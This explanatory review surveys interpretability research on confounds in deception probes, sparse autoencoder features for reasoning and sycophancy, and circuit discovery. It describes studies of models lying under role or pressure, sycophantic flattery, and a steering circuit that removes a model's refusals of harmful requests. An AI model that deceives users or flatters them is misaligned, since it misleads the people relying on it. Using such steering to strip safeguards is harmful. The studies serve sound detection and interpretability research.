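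Part of that similarity arises because the second probe's positive examples are pictures that scored highly on the first probe, so the second would partly recover the first's direction even if the mistakes were random. Some of the misclassified pictures may also contain real features of the concept, such as car-like wheels on a truck. The procedure is therefore better for finding possible confounds than for measuring how much a probe depends on them. For a lie detector, a researcher could compare honest answers that the probe flags with honest answers that it doesn't flag, and look for what the flagged ones have in common.

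### One kind of deception or several

Natarajan and colleagues examined wrongly flagged answers, many of which involved fiction. In another case, a system prompt told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When asked whether Boeing had known of software problems before two fatal crashes, the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged this answer, but a probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not.

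The team's explanation is that there are several kinds of deception and each needs its own probe. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting *targeted probes* on ten datasets. The standard probe's AUROC averaged 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

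The last figure is inflated, because the team picked each winner after seeing the results. When they picked a winner on half of a dataset and checked it on the other half, the winner was the same 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the preferences are partly real. In new synthetic data covering 16 kinds of deception, the probe for a given kind ranked among the top three for 8 of them, compared with about three by chance. But the team created those data by prompting the model to engage in each kind of deception or to refrain from it, so the label could again be read from the prompt. The probes also overlapped a good deal, with scores from six of them, including those for white lies, evasion and forgery, correlating at 0.84 to 0.97.

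Compliance could also explain cases like the Boeing one, where the truthful answer breaks the role. On a dataset where models face pressure to deny facts they know, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance. A mismatch in the kind of deception could reduce a probe to chance, but a score below chance suggests that something in the honest answers raised the probe's deception score. The best targeted probe reached 0.697. The team didn't test whether this gain came from a closer match to the kind of deception or from instructions that happened to weaken the confound.

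Results from Ying and colleagues also give reason to keep looking for a general detector. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. But a single probe trained on all of their datasets did well on every one, so two kinds of lying can share a direction even if probes transfer poorly between them. However, like Devbunova's repaired probe, the joint probe may have learned a separate cue for each dataset. A harder test would be to train a probe on all kinds of lying but one and test it on the kind left out.

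## Sparse autoencoder features that respond to words rather than reasoning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so it avoids the labeling problems of probes. But confounds return when researchers compare two sets of texts to decide which features belong to a behavior. For example, researchers commonly look for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. The solutions are full of words like "wait" and "therefore", so the selected features may respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

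### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths, most of which are zero and none negative. Its decoder rebuilds *h* from the features' directions, weighted by these strengths. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

loss = (distance between *h* and its reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is a sparsity penalty on every active feature. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the *K* strongest features.

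The loss used to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) does not favor features that matter for behavior. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training text, in which some short sequences appear millions of times more often than others, so memorizing them reduces the loss the most. When they gave each token its own fixed vector, so that features no longer had to reconstruct single tokens, fewer than 5% of features responded to single tokens.

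### Choosing features by comparing texts

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that they had selected in the usual way. They took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from written-out reasoning, either on hard math problems or on general questions, and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text. For every feature, they recorded its highest strength in each passage and calculated *Cohen's d*:

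d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation within the groups

They kept the 100 features with the highest *d*. The average *d* of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset, so the features did separate the two kinds of text.

The passages in this comparison also differ in topic, layout and vocabulary, so they are far from a matched contrast. Only a feature's highest strength in a passage counts, so a single "wait" can be enough for a high score. The choice of dataset also strongly affected which features ranked highest. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features from the math problems and the top 100 from the general questions shared only 11 to 32.

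*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts matches to a broad list of phrases that signal a change of mind, and "wait" accounts for 87% of them. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), the word often introduces a new consideration before the probability of the model's answer jumps, and a check or restatement after the jump. A feature that only detects "wait" will therefore tend to be active when a model reconsiders. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) treats one SAE feature as a proxy for exploratory reasoning and self-correction, but the texts that activate a feature most can't show whether it responds to self-correction or to the words that express it.

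### Why a sparsity penalty keeps the recurring word

Ma and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why an SAE might learn the word instead of the reasoning. They write an activation on reasoning text as

*h* = *a* *v*₁ + *b* *g*

Here *v*₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and *a* is the cue's strength. The random vector *g* represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the choice of steps. It is spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, and *b* sets its strength.

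Suppose the SAE has a feature for each of these *k* directions, all at right angles to each other. Minimizing the loss then shrinks the component along each direction by λ/2, or to zero if it is smaller than that. If *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.4, this threshold is 0.2, so the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The varied part has the same total size, but if it spreads over 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1. Only about 5 components pass the threshold, and the varied part keeps about 1% of its squared length. With 4 directions, it would keep about half.

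The researchers prove that the retained share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and they derive a similar limit for SAEs that keep the *K* strongest features. But they assume that the cue is the only stable part of the activation. If backtracking had its own direction, shared across differently worded examples, the penalty would preserve that direction too. The model therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning but doesn't establish that SAEs do, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

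### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

In the first experiment, *token injection*, the team found the tokens that activate each feature most strongly in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight methods, including putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, and inserting common two- or three-token sequences. They then calculated Cohen's *d* between 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages and classified the feature by its largest effect, if that effect was statistically significant. The last column below gives the chance, calculated from *d*, that a random altered passage activates the feature more than a random unaltered one, assuming the activations in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

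| Cohen's *d* | Classification | Chance of higher activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | At least 71% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 64–71% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 56–64% |
| Below 0.2 | Context-dependent | Below 56% |

The study covers 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, inserting a few tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidate features. Across all 22, the range was 43% to 96%. These figures include weakly token-driven features, some of which responded only slightly. The effect was large for 23% to 66% of features in the main configurations, but for only 1% to 8% in the older Gemma 2 models.

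With 500 passages per group, even a *d* of 0.2 is about three standard errors, so picking the best of eight methods doesn't explain the result. A more serious problem is that the comparison passages were unaltered, so a feature that responds to any out-of-place word would also count as token-driven. Inserting random words into the comparison passages would have ruled this out.

The effect was also smaller for typical features than on average. In one configuration, inserted tokens raised average activation from 417 to 550, nearly matching the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

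### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration. They showed Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that most activated a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate the feature, and paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning meant to leave it inactive. A non-reasoning text succeeded if it reached more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase succeeded if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. This continued for up to ten rounds, or until there were three successes of each kind.

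Finally, Gemini classified each feature by whether it met the study's three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The feature had to be active on reasoning, stay inactive on other text containing reasoning-like words, and stay active when the reasoning was reworded. None of the 248 features in the main configurations met all three criteria, nor did any of the 126 in the other configurations.

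One feature in Gemma-3-4B, for example, responded to a passage about sharing 17 candies between two children. It also responded to a passage in which someone assembling a bookshelf writes "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". It did not respond to a paraphrase of the candy problem that dropped the first person but kept the division. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects first-person planning language.

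That conclusion fits the examples, but working out which board goes at the bottom is arguably reasoning. Some paraphrases also left out the reasoning they were supposed to preserve. In one case, the original writer plans how to approach the ethical concerns of AI, while the paraphrase is just a statement that the risks are greatest during data collection. With up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, Gemini could probably have found a few for many useful features. The study includes no feature already known to track reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether any feature could have passed.

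### What a feature can do besides detecting a word

These tests show which texts activate a feature, but not what the feature does in the model. In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified three top features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. On AIME, a math competition, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two features and didn't change for the third. Several of these changes are large, although the paper's abstract describes them as minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the steering disrupted the model's output in general. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the features contribute to reasoning.

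Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, deliberately looked for features linked to "wait". They used a crosscoder, a type of SAE trained on two models at once, in this case a reasoning model and its base model. They estimated how much each of its 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability of "wait", averaged over 620 reasoning traces. They then steered with the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

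Some of the positive features only made the model repeat "wait". Others changed how it continued, such as by returning to an earlier step or wrapping up with an answer. A feature linked to a word may therefore still play a role in reasoning. But these examples all come from one prompt about prime numbers, and the output that the team describes as uncertainty is mostly the phrase "I don't know" repeated.

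Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, offer better evidence that backtracking involves more than producing certain words. They computed a direction without an SAE, by subtracting the base model's overall average activation from its average shortly before a reasoning model backtracks. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, even though the direction does not directly promote "wait" or "but". They did measure backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", but they had checked this count against human and GPT-4o judgments.

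The direction poorly predicted when the model would backtrack on its own, and Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals work together. If so, testing features one at a time could reject every feature even though together they carry the information. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their results are good evidence against labeling a feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text, but much weaker evidence that SAEs contain nothing about reasoning.

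### Sycophancy features and lavish praise

The same problem arises with sycophancy. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, tried to avoid it by comparing seven levels of sycophancy instead of two groups. A model rewrote a neutral reply at three higher levels of sycophancy and three lower ones. The team kept the features of Llama 3.1 8B whose average strength never fell from one level to the next, going from the neutral reply to either the most or the least sycophantic one. They reasoned that an incidental feature is less likely to rise steadily. But the number of exclamation marks or superlatives can rise steadily too, and a feature whose four averages came in random order would still pass in a given direction 1 time in 24.

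The researchers checked for such confounds. From the lowest level of sycophancy to the highest, the rate of polite words tripled and a measure of positive sentiment doubled, but replies did not simply get longer. A language model also rated the replies on seven attributes. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlated with the total activation of the selected features and with the total activation of equally large random sets of features.

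| Attribute of the reply | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Submissive language | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Conforming to the user's beliefs | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Failing to correct false assumptions | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The table does not support Bohacek and colleagues' conclusion that the features track sycophancy and not surface confounds. Beating random features shows only that the selected ones track something in the replies, which could be politeness or positive sentiment, two of the confounds the team set out to exclude. The two attributes closest to the definitions of sycophancy in the first section, which concern a user's beliefs and false claims, have almost no correlation with the features. One reason is that the rewrites rarely differed in whether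 they corrected the user, while their flattery scores ranged from 0 to the maximum of 4.

The features' labels also point to lavish praise. An automatic method labeled one feature "God's omnipresence and timeless nature", and the team relabeled it as sycophantic elevation through divine and cosmic praise. The original label may better describe what the feature detects in general.

Setting the selected features to zero lowered the model's sycophancy score to 0.33, the same as with the best system prompt, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary steering method. That was the best of ten versions, tested on 50 prompts. The score measures validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. To separate praise from agreement, the researchers would need plainly worded replies that endorse a user's mistake and gushing replies that correct it.

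### Learning features from longer passages

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train *chunk-level* SAEs, which average a model's activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. In a 128-token passage, the activation at a single "wait" has a weight of only 1/128 in the average, while anything present throughout the passage keeps its full strength. Averaging within a passage has the same weakness as aggregating across queries, because a style or topic that runs through the whole passage survives.

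One version, Mean-Chunk, learns to rebuild a passage's average. Another, Cross-Chunk, learns to predict the average of a neighboring passage, which encourages it to ignore exact wording. But neighboring passages usually share a topic, so Cross-Chunk may favor the incidental context that a researcher explaining flattery or refusal wants to remove.

The team trained these SAEs and two token-level ones on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and sampled 1,000 features from each. A language model judged whether a feature's strongest examples shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, could explain. Of the Mean-Chunk features, 34.8% passed, compared with 17.2% of those from BatchTopK, a standard token-level SAE.

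Wang and colleagues varied the words and the reasoning separately, much as Devbunova did with format and context. They chose one feature for each of five types of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and induction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then wrote some passages with the reasoning but without the cue words, and others with cue words but without the reasoning. A backtracking passage without cue words might describe travelers who find their route blocked and try another. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of these passages, while the features from the two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%.

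The team also averaged the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages correctly ignored. A feature that is never active would score 50%, but BatchTopK scored only 46.6% and the other token-level SAE 25.9%. Three versions of a third chunk-level design, which combines the other two, scored 59% to 64%, a clear but modest improvement.

However, the test favors the chunk-level SAEs. The cue-only passages kept words that strongly activated the token-level features, and the cue-free passages removed them. Nobody wrote passages around the words or themes that most activate Mean-Chunk's features. For example, its backtracking feature might respond to stories about obstacles, so a fair test would include stories about obstacles in which nobody changes plans.

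The passages also describe other people's reasoning, and Ma and colleagues likewise measured features while models read existing text. A feature that recognizes a change of plan in a story may not influence the model when it revises its own answer. Testing this requires changing the feature while the model solves a problem, as Troitskii and colleagues did.

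## Circuits that change with the wording of the prompt

Researchers find circuits by altering a model's components and measuring how its answer changes, so a circuit is better evidence of how the model does something than a list of texts that activate a feature. But some components may be in the circuit only because of how the prompts were worded.

### Three runs on one pair of sentences

To study subject-verb agreement, Wu and colleagues use pairs such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". A singular verb should follow the first and a plural verb the second. They summarize the model's output as

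*M* = probability of singular verbs − probability of plural verbs

The basic technique, *activation patching*, takes three runs. In the *clean run*, the prompt is "The book on the table", and *M* might be 0.7. In the *corrupted run*, the prompt is "The books on the table", and *M* might be −0.5. In the *patched run*, the prompt is "The book on the table" again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If *M* drops to 0.4, the component's effect is 0.3, out of a total difference of 1.2 between the clean and corrupted runs.

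Activations can be replaced in either direction. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether one component is enough to restore the singular verb, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether that component is necessary. A component that matters can seem unnecessary in the second test if another carries the same information, just as deleting one of the student's two personal sentences barely reduced the flattery.

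Researchers now mostly patch *edges* instead of whole components. An edge is the connection through which one component, such as an attention head, receives the output of an earlier one. GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million, so researchers often estimate each edge's effect from gradients instead of patching every edge individually.

### From edge scores to a circuit

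Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual method for finding a circuit. The researcher scores every edge on every prompt pair, averages each edge's scores over the dataset, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces enough of the model's behavior, generally at least 80%.

To measure how much a circuit reproduces, the researcher runs the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit fixed at its corrupted value:

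faithfulness = (*M* of circuit − *M* of corrupted run) / (*M* of full model − *M* of corrupted run)

If the circuit alone gives an *M* of 0.46, its faithfulness is 0.96/1.2, or 0.8. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run. The score can exceed 1, for example when the excluded edges made the right answer less likely.

The ratio is unreliable when the full model barely distinguishes the two prompts, because the denominator is then close to zero. For one pair in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges scored within 0.27 of perfect, while some larger circuits were off by about 80. Wu and colleagues traced such extreme values mainly to small denominators, so a very bad score on a single prompt does not mean that the circuit lacks an important edge.

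### What the corrupted prompt leaves out

The two sentences about books differ in only one word. Components that represent the table, or that make a verb likely to come next, compute nearly the same values in both runs, so patching them has little effect. The circuit therefore explains why the verb is singular but not why the model produces a verb.

Another of Wu and colleagues' tasks uses sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13", which the model should continue with a number above 45. The corrupted version starts the war in 1301, so almost any two digits would make sense. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the lower limit from whatever makes the model write a year.

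A poor choice of contrast can let incidental context take over the explanation. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, show this with circuits made of SAE features. They don't use patching. Instead, they link two features in successive SAE layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar, and give each link a score:

score = share of target prompts with the link − share of contrast prompts with the link

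The team builds the circuit from the 30 highest-scoring links and steers the model with the features in it. The contrast prompts serve the same purpose as a corrupted prompt, but they are not paired with individual target prompts.

The target prompts for sycophancy are multiple-choice questions in which a person first states an opinion. The team kept these prompts fixed, along with a set of toxic prompts for a second circuit, and varied the contrast prompts for Gemma-2-2B. For the last row of the table, they redrew both the target and contrast prompts at random. Overlap is the *Jaccard index*, the number of links two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of 100 links that share 50 have an overlap of 0.33. The reductions are drops in the average toxicity score and in the probability of the sycophantic answer.

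| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: overlap with original | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap with original | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample from the same domain | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Web pages | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Both sets redrawn | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

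When the contrast prompts were Wikipedia articles or web pages, the sycophancy circuit shared no links with the original, and steering with it didn't work. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the score can't isolate sycophancy when the contrast prompts lack the multiple-choice format. Lettered answer options presumably distinguish a survey question from an encyclopedia article far better than sycophancy does. The toxicity circuit survived because offensive content distinguishes the toxic prompts from ordinary text.

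Even within the same domain, a new sample of contrast prompts produced a circuit with 80% less effect on sycophancy. The circuit from the redrawn sets overlapped with the original about as much as this one did but had five times the effect, so overlap is a poor indicator of whether a circuit works.

For refusal, the team matched the prompts more closely, comparing the same harmful request with and without a system prompt that makes the model comply, so the topic of the request could not separate the two groups. Steering with the resulting circuit cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from 89% to 0% on 100 test requests. But the system prompt still differs between the groups, as it did in the training data for many lie detectors.

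### Template groups that share almost no edges

Even with a well-chosen corrupted prompt, the circuit may depend on the sentence frame that both prompts share. Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 agreement prompts from different templates. They identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt and compared every pair. They used a circuit size at which the average circuit came within 0.2 of perfect faithfulness.

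The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks, one about years and one about names. The team concludes that models use different circuits for different templates, and argues that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task because a task can have unlimited templates.

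The circuits within each group overlap substantially, so the difference between groups is not just noise. But that difference may depend less on wording than on where a template puts the noun that changes. In "The farmers that the doctor", the clean and corrupted prompts differ in the last word, so the information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The farmer from the doctors", they differ in the second word, so attention heads must carry the information forward to that position. If this is what separates the two groups, the lack of overlap between them is unsurprising, and rewording that leaves the noun in place might change the circuit much less.

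Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which a difference between circuits affected the output. A circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs when they patched it on another. This result is more informative than edge overlap because it tests what the circuit does, but it is a single example.

### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

Rai and colleagues ran such tests systematically on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. In *indirect object identification*, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should answer "Mary". In *entity binding*, it reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one. The other two tasks are addition and continuing a repeated sequence.

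The team found a circuit for each variant of a task and tested it on the other variants. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than a noise estimate.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
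| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, but 101 of the 136 pairs were from entity binding, and the rule counts even a small loss as a failure if it is reliable. Some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

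One-way transfer doesn't require two separate mechanisms. In one case, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. The smaller mechanism may be part of the larger one. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence that the model handles variants of one task differently.

Rai and colleagues then showed why an ordinary faithfulness score would not reveal this. They mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, using the top 5% of edges.

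| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. Averaging had therefore combined two mechanisms, and a researcher could not have told this from the high scores. If averaging did the same with two templates for one task, a researcher could easily mistake the combined circuit for a single mechanism.

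Averaging can also drop a mechanism that few prompts use. An edge that scores 1 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt.

### Different circuits that do the same job

The opposite error is to infer two mechanisms from two circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and the template fixed and varied only how common the words were. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. Each prompt consists of 16 random words, five of which appear twice. They drew the words from four *frequency bands*, based on how often the words occur in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed words from all four bands.

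Three samples per condition and five Pythia models yielded 75 circuits. The team used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if patching them changes the output by less than a set threshold. If two edges carry the same information, removing one has little effect, so ACDC drops it, and the other then becomes necessary. Small differences in the prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps.

The circuits looked specialized, but circuits from the same band also differed substantially. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, only 15% of all the edges found appeared in all five conditions, but repeated samples from the same band gave circuits with an average overlap of just 0.385. Those same-band circuits worked equally well on each other's prompts.

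The circuits also mostly worked across bands. In Pythia-1.4b, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. In models above 70 million parameters, the strict core, which contains only edges found in all five conditions, recovered 14% to 67% of the full circuits' accuracy, and the edges found in at least three conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the performance missing from the strict core.

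Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges specific to one band helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped that band. This result is probably weaker than it sounds. Adding the edges closed the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuits, so they seem to include some that several bands share.

Pythia-1.4b was an important exception to the averages. Its circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% right on the two more common bands, but its circuits from the common bands got only 72% right on the rarer ones. The circuits for rare words were larger, and the extra edges evidently helped. The bands may therefore share a mechanism even though their circuits are not fully interchangeable.

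Another experiment swapped activations between prompts at the position where the model predicts the next word. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. But the swaps that worked best were in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer, so they provide little evidence about how the model found it.

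### Checking that the tests can detect two mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms to check that a circuit can fail a transfer test. The first token of the prompt is a cue that determines whether a small transformer should find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, or ignore the rest of the context and answer from a table it memorized in training.

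Of ten such models, seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads above the first layer disrupted copying but not recall of the memorized table, and ablating the MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) did the reverse. These ablations established the two mechanisms before any circuit discovery.

The same procedure then found circuits for each cue. Circuits for the same cue overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different cues overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their size alone, and edges specific to one cue did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a complete separation between copying and memory. Differences inside a pretrained model may be much subtler. The method also ignores differences in where an edge acts, because it keeps or removes each edge at all positions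 together.

The evaluation method can also make a circuit seem to transfer. In *edge-level* evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean activations, while in *source-level* evaluation, all outgoing edges of a component with at least one selected edge carry them. If an attention head feeds 50 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, source-level evaluation also restores the other 49.

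This raised the strict core's accuracy from 12% to about 97% in Pythia-1.4b, and by 22 percentage points in the smallest model. A source-level transfer test could therefore make an incomplete circuit look interchangeable with the others when most of the performance comes from edges outside it.

### Wording and word frequency

Edge overlap can't settle the dispute between these studies. Bayat Makou and colleagues found low overlap between circuits that did the same job. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred neither way. That difference is too small to identify the seven pairs from overlap alone.

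Circuit overlap between templates also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the overlap between different tasks. Wu and colleagues examined models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping they would use one circuit for every template. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but overlap between different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the increase did not show that the templates had come to share a mechanism.

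The near-zero overlap between the circuits for Wu and colleagues' template groups is too extreme to dismiss and may well reflect different mechanisms. To find out, a researcher would have to test a circuit from each group on the other group's prompts.

The studies also changed different parts of the prompt. Replacing common words with rare ones keeps every word's role and position, whereas changing the template can move the decisive word or add steps to the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their frequency experiment on subject-verb agreement with one fixed template, and the circuits again transferred well between frequency bands. Together with Wu and colleagues' result for the same task, this suggests that agreement circuits depend much more on sentence structure than on word frequency.

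The standards for transfer differ too. Bayat Makou and colleagues count correct answers, so they miss cases where the right answer loses some of its lead but still ranks first. Rai and colleagues measure how much of the logit difference the circuit reproduces. By this stricter standard, the gap between rare and common words in Pythia-1.4b might count as one-way transfer. Rai and colleagues also fixed the size of their circuits, and their entity binding circuit reproduced only 60% of the behavior on its own task. Some failures to transfer may therefore be due to missing edges rather than separate mechanisms.

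The seven pairs that failed both ways are still hard to explain as noise, so some variants probably use different mechanisms. But the word frequency results show that researchers can't assume that the mechanisms differ whenever two circuits look different.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

To avoid merging mechanisms, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before averaging. For each prompt, their method scores every edge and marks the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total attribution. It then compresses each prompt's pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers, clusters the prompts by similarity, and produces a separate circuit for each cluster.

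When the dataset contained different tasks, the method separated them without seeing any labels. For GPT-2 small, it produced seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. On the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, all of the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in a cluster that one variant dominated, compared with 50% for random groups.

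The circuits from those clusters were less clear-cut. In four of the seven cases, different circuits covered different variants, and a fifth case showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a similar division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering gave no consistent improvement over random groups. The researchers also gave the method the number of variants, which they would not know for an ordinary dataset.

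Clustering relies on edge scores, which can differ between prompts even when the mechanism is the same, so a cluster might reflect only a template's layout. Rai and colleagues treat their clusters as hypotheses. The obvious next step is to test each cluster's circuit on the other clusters' prompts.

### Repeating the extraction

Repeated extraction addresses a different problem, the edges that enter a circuit by chance. In the frequency experiment, 27% to 79% of a circuit's edges were missing from at least one of the three samples from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. This takes a lot of computation, since their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.

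Better edge scores can also make circuits more stable. The popular method EAP-IG adapts integrated gradients by multiplying the total change in an activation by its average gradient on the path from the corrupted to the clean prompt. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 10 in the first half of the path and stays there, while its gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 10 × 0.5 = 5, but the output rose by 10.

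Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change in each step by the gradient in that step, which gives 10 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 10. They compared the two methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts. The circuits from their method overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

Neither remedy helps if all the prompts follow one template, just as averaging did not help when every query was medical. The researcher has to vary the template between extractions, or at least test the final circuit on a template not used to find it.

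### Pooling features over paraphrases

Some researchers build circuits from features instead of attention heads and MLP blocks. They replace the MLP blocks with *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but reproduce a block's output. They can then compute an *attribution graph* for a single prompt, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The transcoders have the same set of features for every prompt, even when the wording changes, so researchers can pool the features' scores over paraphrases.

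Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, look for features that carry a particular fact. They edit Gemma-2-2B's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compare the attribution graphs before and after the edit. They also released a tool that pools each feature's score over rephrasings of the fact, though they did not evaluate it. One way to pool scores is a *power mean*:

pooled score = (average of score^*p*)^(1/*p*)

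Suppose one feature scores 2 on each of five paraphrases, while another scores 10 on one and 0 on the rest. The first feature's average is 2 whatever the value of *p*. The second's is also 2 with *p* = 1, the ordinary average, but it rises to about 4.5 with *p* = 2 and falls to 0.4 with *p* = ½. A small *p* therefore helps researchers remove features that respond to one particular wording, while a large *p* favors those features.

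Pooling across paraphrases can't remove side effects of the edit itself, which may recur in every paraphrase. Across 500 edits, 94% of the features in the edited models' graphs counted as new. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on related prompts that the edit should not affect. They kept only features that changed more than nearly all features did on those prompts, which left 14%.

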